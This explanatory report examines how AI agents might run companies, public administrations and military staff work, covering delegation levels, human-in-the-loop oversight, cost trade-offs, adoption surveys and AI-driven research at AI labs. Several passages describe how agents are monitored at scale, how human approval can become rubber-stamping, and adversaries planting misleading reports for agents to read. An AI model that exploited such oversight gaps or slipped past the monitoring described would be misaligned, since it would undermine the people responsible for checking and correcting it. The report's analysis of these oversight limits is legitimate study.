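# Agentic enterprises, agentic governments and agentic warfare: what it would mean for AI agents to run organisations and military operations

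## What does it mean for AI agents to run an organisation?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems, with limited instruction. Companies, public administrations and armed forces are giving agents work that clerks, caseworkers and staff officers used to do. Some advocates expect agents eventually to carry out whole processes, while people mainly set goals, handle exceptions and answer for the results. A company that works this way is an agentic enterprise, and a public administration that does so is an agentic government. Agentic warfare is the use of agents across military intelligence, planning and command to shorten the time between information and decision. The term does not necessarily imply autonomous weapons, and much of what its proponents describe is staff work.

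Whether agents can run an organisation depends a good deal on what "run" means. People use the word for anything from drafting letters to deciding which letters to write.

### What an agent is and how it works

Neither researchers nor the companies that build AI agents have an agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of the companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (LLMs are large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots). These definitions cover slightly different systems. For example, a program that calls a language model once, to read the amount off an invoice, and then pays by fixed rules would arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it would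 not meet Anthropic's because a programmer chose the steps in advance.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, proposes a definition of an AI agent that includes "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this definition would exclude an agent that broke its guardrails, just when a court needed a definition that covered it. It seems better to define an agent by what it does and to treat whether it follows instructions as a separate question.

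A language model alone only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), by Scale AI, an American company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments, describes this as a continuous loop of interpreting, acting, observing and updating.

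Suppose a manufacturer has not paid a supplier's €12,000 invoice for 500 valves, and the supplier sends a complaint with the invoice attached. The agent that handles the accounts inbox reads the message and extracts the invoice number, the quantity and the sum. It then plans to find the purchase order, compare it with the warehouse's record of what arrived, and check what the contract says about short deliveries. To carry out the plan, it uses tools, which here are ordinary business programs that it can query or command. The warehouse record shows 460 valves, but the haulier's delivery note shows 500. The plan did not cover this conflict, so the agent adds a step and asks the warehouse to recount. The recount confirms 460. The agent then pays €11,040 for the valves that arrived and asks the supplier for a credit note for the other €960. Finally, it records what it read, which programs it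 used, what it paid and on whose authority.

The recount distinguishes the agent from older office automation. Firms have long had software that matches invoices to orders, pays when the numbers agree, and stops for a person to take over when they don't. The agent instead continued, taking a step that no programmer had specified.

That freedom makes permissions and records more important than they were for the older software. An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, systems and data it has permission to use. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege, traceable identity and auditability as the first of ten principles for managing agents. In the valve example, least privilege would let the agent read purchase orders but not change the supplier's bank details. A traceable identity would tie the payment to this agent rather than to a shared office login. Auditability would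 let someone work out, months later, why €960 went unpaid.

A firm could also split the job among several agents. One reads the inbox, another compares documents, a third drafts the reply, and a coordinating agent hands out the tasks and checks the results. A group of agents that divide a task, pass work to one another and check or combine the results is called a multi-agent system. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), generally reserves the term "agentic AI" for such co-ordinated groups and uses "AI agent" for the single system. Vendors rarely make this distinction, and a product with "agentic" in its name may contain one agent or many.

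### A ladder of delegation

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to take a class of actions, rather than asking it for advice. It comes in degrees, and engineers have long graded automation this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles to the levels now used for self-driving cars.

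*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a helpful scale. It describes five ways of building an agent to handle the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent researches, analyses and writes by itself, and the user can only read its log or switch it off. The paper keeps the agent's model and tools the same at every level to show that autonomy is a designer's choice, separate from capability. A simple agent that runs calculations unwatched all day has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step. Similarly, a finance director can leave a model's authority unchanged even as the model gets much better at accounting.

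Feng and colleagues sort their levels of autonomy by the user's role, but for organisations it is more useful to sort them by what the agent has authority to do.

| Rung | What the agent does about the valves | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Explains why the invoice and the warehouse record differ | Decide, pay and write to the supplier |
| Drafts | Prepares the payment and the letter | Approve each one before it takes effect |
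| Acts under supervision | Pays and writes | Watch the cases as they go through, and stop or correct them |
| Acts alone within limits | Settles any dispute under €1,000 and passes on the rest | Handle what it passes on, and check samples |
| Directs other agents | Starts from a goal such as fewer late payments, sets sub-goals and assigns the work to other agents | Set the goal and answer for the result |

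When an agent only advises or drafts, the clerks still run the process, however much of the typing the agent does, because nothing happens to the supplier until a clerk acts. It is arguable whether an agent runs the process when it acts under supervision. The agent pays, but a person watches each payment, so the firm can settle only as many disputes as that person can watch. Once the agent acts alone within limits, the number of disputes no longer depends on how many payments a person can watch. People see the exceptions and the totals, and the agent runs the settling of small disputes in roughly the sense that a branch manager runs a branch.

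Running an organisation involves not only running processes but also deciding what work needs doing, dividing it up and assigning it. An agent takes over these tasks only when it directs other agents. How much of the organisation's work the agents cover also matters, so a firm whose agents direct one another only in sorting the post is not an agentic enterprise.

An agent's official rung may also differ from its real one. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and a clerk who approves four hundred drafts a day without reading them has in effect let the agent act alone, though nobody decided that it should. In multi-agent systems, the "user" who approves an agent's work may itself be an AI agent under Feng and colleagues' scheme. That is a sensible way to describe the software, but it lets a vendor truthfully report that every payment had an approver when no person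 saw any of them. The ladder above counts only approval by a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and armed forces have an older shorthand for the same problem. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. A civilian assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also labels its highest level of autonomy "human-out-of-the-loop".

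At the drafting rung a person is in the loop, and at the supervised rung a person is on the loop. When an agent acts alone within limits, a person may be on the loop or out of it. Suppose someone checks the agent's payments at five o'clock each day. That person is on the loop if the bank holds payments until evening, but if the money leaves at once and cannot be recovered, the check is only an audit and the person is out of the loop. The person's position therefore depends on the action and how fast it takes effect, so the same agent can have a person in the loop for large payments and on the loop for small ones.

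Writers do not always distinguish clearly between being "in the loop" and "on the loop". In one passage, Scale AI describes commanders as "on the loop" when "higher-level courses of action are presented for decision" (a course of action is one candidate plan for achieving a military objective). But a commander who must choose a plan before anything happens is still in the loop for that choice, and is on the loop only for the analysis that produced the options. Elsewhere, the same paper uses "on the loop" to mean supervising a system that acts without approval, which gives the system much more authority. Scale AI acknowledges that the in/on/off scheme is too coarse and calls for "graded delegation by mission type".

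Humans can be out of the loop even when no AI agent is involved. Scale AI points to Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, air-defence systems that, once activated, can detect and engage an incoming missile faster than any chain of command could respond. These systems are designed for a narrow job, whereas proponents of agentic warfare want to speed up the much wider work of interpreting events and making plans.

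### Where the three phrases come from

Scale AI did much to popularise the term "agentic warfare". On 23 April 2025 the defence website War on the Rocks published *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025), which set out a theory under that name. In this theory, agents for intelligence, logistics and planning would work in parallel, test one another's ideas and pass options to human decision-makers. Smaller staffs would handle more information, and the first country to adopt the method would gain an overwhelming advantage. Tadross and Strohmeyer worked for Scale AI, and the authors disclose "a commercial as well as patriotic interest". The article supports the theory with a fictional scene set in March 2026 and many predictions, but it reports no trial in which a staff with agents outperformed a staff without them.

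A week later Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, used the phrase at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he explains it through Thunderforge, his company's contract to bring agents into American military planning. He said that planning takes a lot of manual labour, but that the real problem is speed. He also said that part of the idea came from work with CSIS, where Jensen directs a research group. The early advocates were therefore a small circle, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view separately.

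When asked about civilian agencies, Wang described "agentic government" as part of "the same thread". It would mean redesigning public services around agents and moving many processes from human in the loop to human on the loop. He discussed all three settings together in TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*, an interview he gave in April that was published in June. Enterprises would become agentic enterprises, he said, and "Governments will become agentic governments. Warfare will become agentic warfare." People would increasingly manage and oversee agents. His company, Scale AI, sold to all three kinds of customer. By the time the interview was published, he had left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" division, and Meta was to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI.

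This is an early use of "agentic enterprise", though not necessarily the first. "Agentic government" also appeared at about the same time in *The Agentic State*, a May 2025 white paper from a Berlin centre that promotes technology in government. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) used the phrase there for their vision of public administration. They too expected a break with the past, which they considered comparable to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century.

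Scale AI continued to build a business around the phrase "agentic warfare". One of its product pages contrasts "Current Warfare", in which decisions take days, with "Agentic Warfare", in which they take minutes. The January 2026 paper repeats the contrast and makes recommendations to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, including more money for the kind of systems the company makes. When The Washington Times (2026) covered that paper, it still described "agentic warfare" as what a high-tech company was calling a new form of combat. A later Scale AI paper, *The Agentic Coalition*, extends the pitch to NATO and the European Union. The idea may still be right, but the phrase came into use as a forecast and a sales argument before there was much agentic warfare to describe.

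### What the three settings share, and where they differ

Wang's grouping has some basis, because a large company, a ministry and a military headquarters are all hierarchies that run on documents. People at the bottom collect information, people in the middle summarise and compare it, and people at the top make decisions based on a few pages. Scale AI traces the military version to the staff system that Napoleon codified in 1803, in which separate sections for operations, intelligence, logistics and plans served one commander. It says American planning for a whole theatre of war can still take up to two years and end in binders that are hard to update. The company has an interest in making the old way look slow, but people who have waited for a permit or a corporate budget will recognise the pattern. Language models can attempt to read, compare, summarise and pass on information in all three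 kinds of organisation.

The settings differ in what happens when the agent makes a mistake. A company has competitors, and the people it deals with can usually leave. If the agent short-pays the valve supplier, the supplier can argue, sue or stop delivering, and a firm that treats enough suppliers this way will see its costs rise. This feedback is slow and imperfect, but it doesn't depend on anyone inside the firm admitting a mistake.

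If an AI agent rejects a citizen's benefit claim, she cannot take it to another state. She relies on the law, which requires the agency to have legal authority for what it does and to treat like cases alike. The requirement to treat like cases alike is in tension with the aim of Ilves and colleagues to make public services "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic". Customising the help people get with a form does little harm, but customising decisions about who qualifies could undermine equal treatment, which depends largely on consistency. They also advise governments to copy what works in companies. This is reasonable for reading and sorting documents, but a public agency may have no right to use a method that raises a company's profits while failing a few customers badly.

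Armed forces face an adversary, and they can kill people. A supplier might occasionally inflate a bill, but an enemy has a strong incentive to study how an agent reads reports and to plant misleading ones. Armies also lack the steady feedback that companies get from customers, since a war plan may go untested for years, or forever. Some military errors can't be reversed. Even Scale AI, which wants commanders to delegate far more than they do now, would grant agents the most freedom where effects are "largely-reversible", time-critical or tightly bounded. It expects that humans will have to decide directly on targeting individuals, fighting in cities and strategic moves that risk escalation, even if that takes longer.

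## Which functions move to agents first, and why?

Which work organisations hand to agents first depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. It also depends on how much less the agent costs than a person, how easily someone can check its work, and whether anyone can reverse an error. Paying invoices is a good candidate on all four counts, while refusing someone a benefit is a poor one on most of them, even though an agent might save far more staff time there.

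### A rule for delegating

A simple inequality combines the four. An organisation gains by delegating a task to an agent when

a + v + qL < h + rL

On the left, *a* is what the agent costs per case, *v* is the cost of checking its work, *q* is the chance that an error by the agent survives the check, and *L* is the loss from such an error. On the right, *h* is what a person costs and *r* is the person's error rate. *L* is smaller when the error can be reversed. An overpayment takes only a few emails to fix if the supplier returns it the next week, but the payer loses the full sum if the supplier has since gone bankrupt.

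The numbers in these two cases are invented, in euros per case.

| Case | a | v | q | L | h | r | Cost with the agent | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | 0.30 | 1 | 2% | 100 | 8 | 1% | 0.30 + 1 + 2 = 3.30 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Refusing a benefit | 2 | 10 | 2% | 5,000 | 60 | 1% | 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 | 60 + 50 = 110 |

In both cases the agent lets through twice as many errors as the person. For the invoice, the agent is still cheaper, because it saves €6.70 in labour and the extra errors cost only €1. For the refusal, the agent saves €48 in labour but the extra errors cost €50, so the caseworker is slightly cheaper.

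Small changes in q or L would reverse the second result. The agent would be cheaper if the loss from a wrong refusal were €4,700 instead of €5,000, or if q were 1.9% instead of 2%. The invoice result is much less sensitive, since L would have to pass €670 before the clerk became the better choice. If the agent's error rate after checking were lower than the person's, a large L would favour the agent. People who disagree about giving agents high-stakes work are therefore often disagreeing about q and r.

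q is hard to measure. If an agency audits 1,000 of the agent's refusals and the true error rate is 2%, it could easily find between 11 and 29 errors by chance, which would put the estimated cost per case between €67 and €157. The rule can therefore settle easy cases like the invoice, but not close ones.

More checking reduces q but raises v. If the agency spent €20 on each check instead of €10 and q fell to 1.5%, the agent's total would drop to €97. But if the only way to check a refusal is to reread the whole file, v is about as large as h and the agent saves nothing. Checks are cheapest where there is an independent record, such as the warehouse's count of the valves.

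*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the cost of checking to explain early adoption. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect automation to keep getting cheaper while checking remains limited by human time, so more and more work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. This pessimistic conclusion comes from a theoretical model and depends on checks staying slow, but some checks are already fast. For example, a program that compares payments with a bank statement needs almost no human time. The argument is stronger for work that leaves no such record. The paper also warns against using AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors.

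In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human intermediaries, including high-stakes ones such as property and job search. This seems to contradict the rule, but intermediaries are expensive, so h is large, and an agent can search and compare thousands of options while the buyer still makes the choice. They also expect agents to do better where the client's wishes are simple. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about schools, commuting, safety and dozens of other things. The buyer's agent therefore has more ways to get it wrong, which raises q.

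Volume also matters, because *a* includes a share of the cost of building the agent. An agent that costs €100,000 to build adds €1 per invoice for a firm with 100,000 invoices, but €100 per invoice for a firm with 1,000. Rare tasks may therefore stay with people even if they would be safe to delegate.

### Where the rule fails

An organisation that applies the rule will usually count only its own losses. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €5,000 in total, but only €300 of that falls on the agency, in staff time on the appeal. The agent then costs the agency €18 per case and the caseworker €63. Even if the agency stopped checking and q rose to 10%, the agent would cost it €32 per case, about half the caseworker's cost, but the full cost to everyone would rise to €502. Catalini and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which deploying unverified agents becomes rational for each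 firm while the risk builds up elsewhere. They propose liability rules that make the firm pay, which in this example would raise the agency's L from €300 towards €5,000.

The rule also treats errors as independent. Human caseworkers make different mistakes, but a hundred copies of one agent may all misread the same regulation at once. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that errors by copies of the same agent, within a firm or across firms, do not cancel out. An appeals office that can correct fifty wrong refusals a week may be overwhelmed by two thousand, so the loss from each error grows with the number that arrive together, even when the average q is low.

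Finally, some things have no agreed value. A claimant may be entitled to a hearing even if hearings never change the outcome. A military staff could assign a figure to a bystander's death and complete the calculation, but choosing that figure would be the moral decision, and the inequality can't determine it. For decisions like these, an organisation has to settle what it may delegate before it compares costs.

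### Why long tasks are harder to hand over

The rule treats a task as a single decision, but much of the appeal of agents is that they carry out many steps in a row, and small error rates compound over those steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. To finish all 20 steps without an error 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

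This model doesn't hold when the agent can recover from its errors. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time at each step, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Then only 0.5% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes 20 steps correctly about 90% of the time. Recovery requires some sign that a step has gone wrong, and an action the agent can still undo. A programming agent often has both, because faulty code tends to fail when the agent runs it. An agent that sends a mistaken refusal letter may not learn of the error until the claimant appeals, which could take months or never happen.

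Steps that correct errors can also introduce new ones, which affects when a person should decide. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each participant either fixes an existing mistake or adds one. The participant with the highest ratio of fixes to new mistakes should decide last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of draft decisions are wrong. An agent corrects 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the right ones, while a clerk corrects 50% and spoils 1%. The agent corrects more errors, but the clerk has the better ratio, so 5.7% of decisions end up wrong if the clerk goes last and 6.1% if the agent does. Hadfield and Koh think people will probably decide last for now, but that this is not inevitable, since a better agent would reverse the order.

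Real failures are not independent either. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tested an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than an even chance on every task, provided the employer can tell in advance which group a task belongs to. Running the agent again won't help with a task it always fails.

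METR mainly measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts they will succeed at a given rate. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to do it. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, because agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, though METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. A payroll office would care more about the horizon at 99% success, which METR doesn't report because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

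METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do two days of an accountant's work. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and agents did worse on messier ones. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the project. An accountant who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years would often be faster, and would know things that no one has written down.

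### What cheaper coordination does to a company

Companies also choose whether to do a task in-house or buy it from outside. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists call these transaction costs. A company keeps an activity in-house when buying it would cost more, and coordination problems inside the company limit how far it can grow.

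Agents could reduce both kinds of cost, with opposite effects on how much work a firm keeps in-house. An agent that collects fifty quotes for bookkeeping makes it easier to outsource the work, while one that keeps track of fifty departments makes it easier to keep them all in one firm. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy.

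Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect bigger firms. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build them without the inclination to shirk that makes employees costly to monitor. A firm's agents may also generate data that improve its other agents, which favours firms that are already large. In one model they discuss, as coordination costs fall, an economy shifts quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, expect one person with agents to be able to work at the scale of a traditional start-up. These are theoretical predictions, and both could come true if very large firms and one-person firms grow at the expense of those in between.

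A firm that outsources work may still be blamed when it goes wrong. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that one organisation may have the model while another has the evidence needed to defend a decision. If the valve buyer rents an agent from a software company, the supplier will still complain to the buyer, and the records the buyer needs to respond may be on the software company's computers. This gives firms a reason to keep a function in-house even when an outside agent is cheaper.

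The economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies is the most useful starting point for middle management. In this theory, workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to people who know more, so that experts don't spend their time on easy cases. If each clerk deals with 100 cases a day and passes on 10, and each of those takes a manager six minutes, the manager spends an hour a day on each clerk and can support eight clerks in an eight-hour day. An agent that deals with 1,000 cases a day and passes on only 5% sends up 50, which take five hours, so the manager can't fully support even two such agents. The agent settles a larger share of its cases alone than a clerk does, but it takes up more of the manager's time because it handles ten times as many cases.

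*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to Garicano's model and predicts that their effect on middle managers depends on how capable the agents are. Agents with the knowledge of ordinary workers make routine work cheap. This raises demand for people who can handle exceptions, so some workers move up into problem-solving. Agents with the knowledge of problem-solvers push the least expert problem-solvers back into routine work. A company might therefore need more managers at first and fewer later. In the main version of the model, everyone has a job because there is always more work worth doing. In an extension where computing power outstrips the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

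Ide and Talamàs also compare agents that work alone with AI that only advises. Advisory AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it solves their hard problems without competing with them for routine work. Total output is higher when agents can work autonomously, but the gains go mainly to the most knowledgeable workers. Ide and Talamàs describe their evidence from law firms and investment banks as anecdotal.

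AI could also let each manager supervise more people, up to a limit. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, divides the time a manager spends on each subordinate into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a part for consequential decisions that can't easily be tried out first. At a newspaper, for example, AI could write the short everyday items, but the choice to publish a disputed article would stay with the editor. If such decisions take 2% of a manager's time per subordinate, the manager can supervise at most 50 people, however much AI is used. Even so, the effect on a hierarchy could be large. By Farach's formula, a company of 2,000 workers needs four layers when each manager supervises eight people, and two layers when each supervises 45.

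Farach works for Microsoft, which sells AI to companies, though he writes in his own name and stresses that he assumed the irreducible part rather than measuring it. He cites two empirical studies that fit the prediction. In a sample of more than 3,100 American public firms, Ewens and Giroud found that firms removed management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. Both studies concern AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that run whole processes.

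These theories agree more about what will limit a company's output than about how large firms will be. As routine work gets cheaper, the limit becomes the people who handle exceptions and check results. Catalini and colleagues add that many of these people learned to judge the work by doing it as juniors. A firm that gives all its junior work to agents may save money for several years and then find that it has nobody qualified to check the agents' work.

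### Seventy government functions, ranked

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) ranks 70 recurring government functions by how ready they are for agents. The Forum wrote it with Capgemini, a consultancy that sells technology services to governments. Experts scored each function from one to four on nine criteria. Three measure potential: whether software can do the work without human judgement, whether the work needs an agent or could use something simpler, and how often it occurs or how much it matters. The other six measure complexity, which covers data quality, the difficulty of connecting systems, staff resistance, the risk of unfairness, how severe and reversible errors would be, and privacy.

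Readiness is the average mark for potential minus the average mark for complexity. Cybersecurity monitoring scored highest, at 2.17 (4.00 for potential minus 1.83 for complexity). Ten functions scored above 1.5, which the Forum calls high readiness, and 25 more scored at least 1.0, which it calls medium. The Forum considers these 35, half of the total, to combine significant potential with manageable complexity. The top ten also include giving public information, managing appointments, validating documents, and preparing and awarding tenders. Benefit calculation, fraud detection and payments are in the medium group. The lower half contains most policy-making and most security work, along with assessing eligibility, allocating grants and responding to crises.

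The Forum recommends early deployment for only the top ten functions and phased preparation for another 25, although PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that all 35, half of the total, were ready for agents "now". The marks are the experts' judgements about a typical government, not measurements of agents at work. They don't always match the Forum's text, which gives eligibility decisions as an example of medium readiness although the ranking puts eligibility assessment 61st.

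The scoring method also makes dangerous functions look more ready than the delegation rule would. Severity of error is only one of six complexity marks, so going from the mildest possible error to the gravest changes the readiness score by just half a point, whereas L in the delegation rule has no upper limit. Fraud detection ranks 13th despite averaging 3 out of 4 for risk and ethical impact, so a government that followed the ranking in order might have agents accusing people of fraud early on.

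The ranking is more persuasive where it separates parts of the same job. Cybersecurity monitoring ranks first, but responding to an attack ranks 51st. Calculating a benefit ranks 12th, far above deciding who is eligible for one. Monitoring and calculation produce a warning or a sum that someone can check, while responding to an attack can cut off a service and an eligibility decision can cut off a person's income.

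### The likely order in each setting

Armed forces divide work in a similar way, but they haven't started with the least dangerous functions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, American headquarters already use AI decision-support systems (software that informs or recommends decisions made by people) to speed up targeting. CSET presents ammunition resupply and the daily planning of air missions as areas where similar tools could help next. The rule would seem to put resupply first, because a mistake there will usually do less harm than a mistake in targeting. But slow targeting also does harm in war, which belongs in h, and commanders say that people keep the final decision to fire. Data matter too, since CSET found that the main obstacle in resupply and air planning was getting information that individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets, rather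 than writing the software.

The table gives the order in which agents seem likely to gain authority in each setting. "Observation" means that a source reports AI already doing the work. In the military case, that work is decision support, and the AI is not necessarily an agent. The government observation is the Forum's report that Ukraine's national assistant has issued more than 7,000 income certificates.

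| Setting | Early | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Answering simple questions and writing short pieces of code (observation); paying routine invoices (inference) | Negotiating with suppliers and settling large disputes (inference) | Closing a plant or entering a new market (inference) |
| Governments | Giving public information and issuing simple certificates (observation) | Calculating benefits and reconciling payments (inference, from the Forum's scores) | Refusing benefits, allocating grants and directing the response to a crisis (inference) |
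| Armed forces | Sorting information for targeting staff (observation) | Planning ammunition resupply and daily air missions (inference, from CSET's case studies) | Deciding to fire or to escalate (inference, from commanders' statements and the size of the loss) |

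## How much of a company's work do agents do today?

Nobody has measured what share of all company work agents do. Surveys count the companies that use AI, and a few AI developers have tried to measure how much of the work agents do in their own research departments. These sources suggest agents do a small part of the work in most companies. Even at Anthropic, which builds agents and has published the most detail, people closely direct most of the research work.

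### How many companies use agents

The US Census Bureau runs the broadest survey. Until November 2025 it asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out a shop that used a chatbot to write its advertisements. It now asks about AI "in any business function". In a comparison by EIG, an American think tank, 10% of firms said yes to the old question in September 2025 and 17.3% to the new one in November. Very little of that jump can be growth in AI use, since the old measure had taken 20 months to rise from 4.6% to 10%.

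On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In later rounds of the survey, it reached about 22% by the summer. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was already 37% in the spring. These figures cover AI of every kind, including a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot, so the share of firms that use agents must be lower.

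The consultancy McKinsey asked about agents directly in a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its sample doesn't look typical of businesses, since nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI, about four times the Census share. The rise among large firms is probably real, but 40% could be well above the share for large firms in general.

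"Scaling" agents in one function is also a fairly low bar, since a large company can belong to the 40% while its agents do nothing in most of its departments. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Technology companies were well ahead of the rest, with 31% scaling agents in software engineering.

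The effect on profits is harder to find. In both years, about 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. That share would not rise if the effect grew only at firms already counted in it. However, the share who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and "significant" value also stayed the same, at about 6%.

Respondents most often reported lower costs in supply-chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Agents are most common in other functions, so other kinds of AI may account for much of the saving.

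McKinsey, which sells help with redesigning workflows, thinks companies gain more when they redesign theirs around AI. Nearly three-quarters of the successful 6% had done this, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group included only 92 respondents, though, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

### How far AI companies have automated their own research

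In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

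By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, so people still closely directed most of the work. AL4 roughly matches the rung on the ladder of delegation where an agent acts under supervision.

People do not always supervise agents closely. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Staff also supervise the agents they start, but they can't watch every action at that volume.

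To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how staff had done each task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

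Even if every rating is right, the 26% could include new work as well as work that researchers used to do. Suppose people lead all 100 of a laboratory's tasks, and cheap agents then let it add 35 agent-led experiments that were not worth running before. Agents now lead 26% of the tasks (35 out of 135), although the researchers still lead their original 100.

Anthropic also has reasons to want a high figure. It sells Claude, and rapid automation would support its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down.

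OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. It said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too rests on the company's own measurements. Among the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, over half still needed a person to intervene, as Help Net Security reported. A success rate that includes these tasks shows what people and agents can do together, which is not the same as what a company can safely delegate. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

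METR, an outside organisation, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

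This supports Anthropic's claim that AI does a lot of useful research work, but it doesn't show that agents run the research. Staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though it heard of signs that this could change soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers speed up. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July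 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At least in this case, the company may have understated how much AI was speeding up its work.

### Why more activity has not meant as much more output

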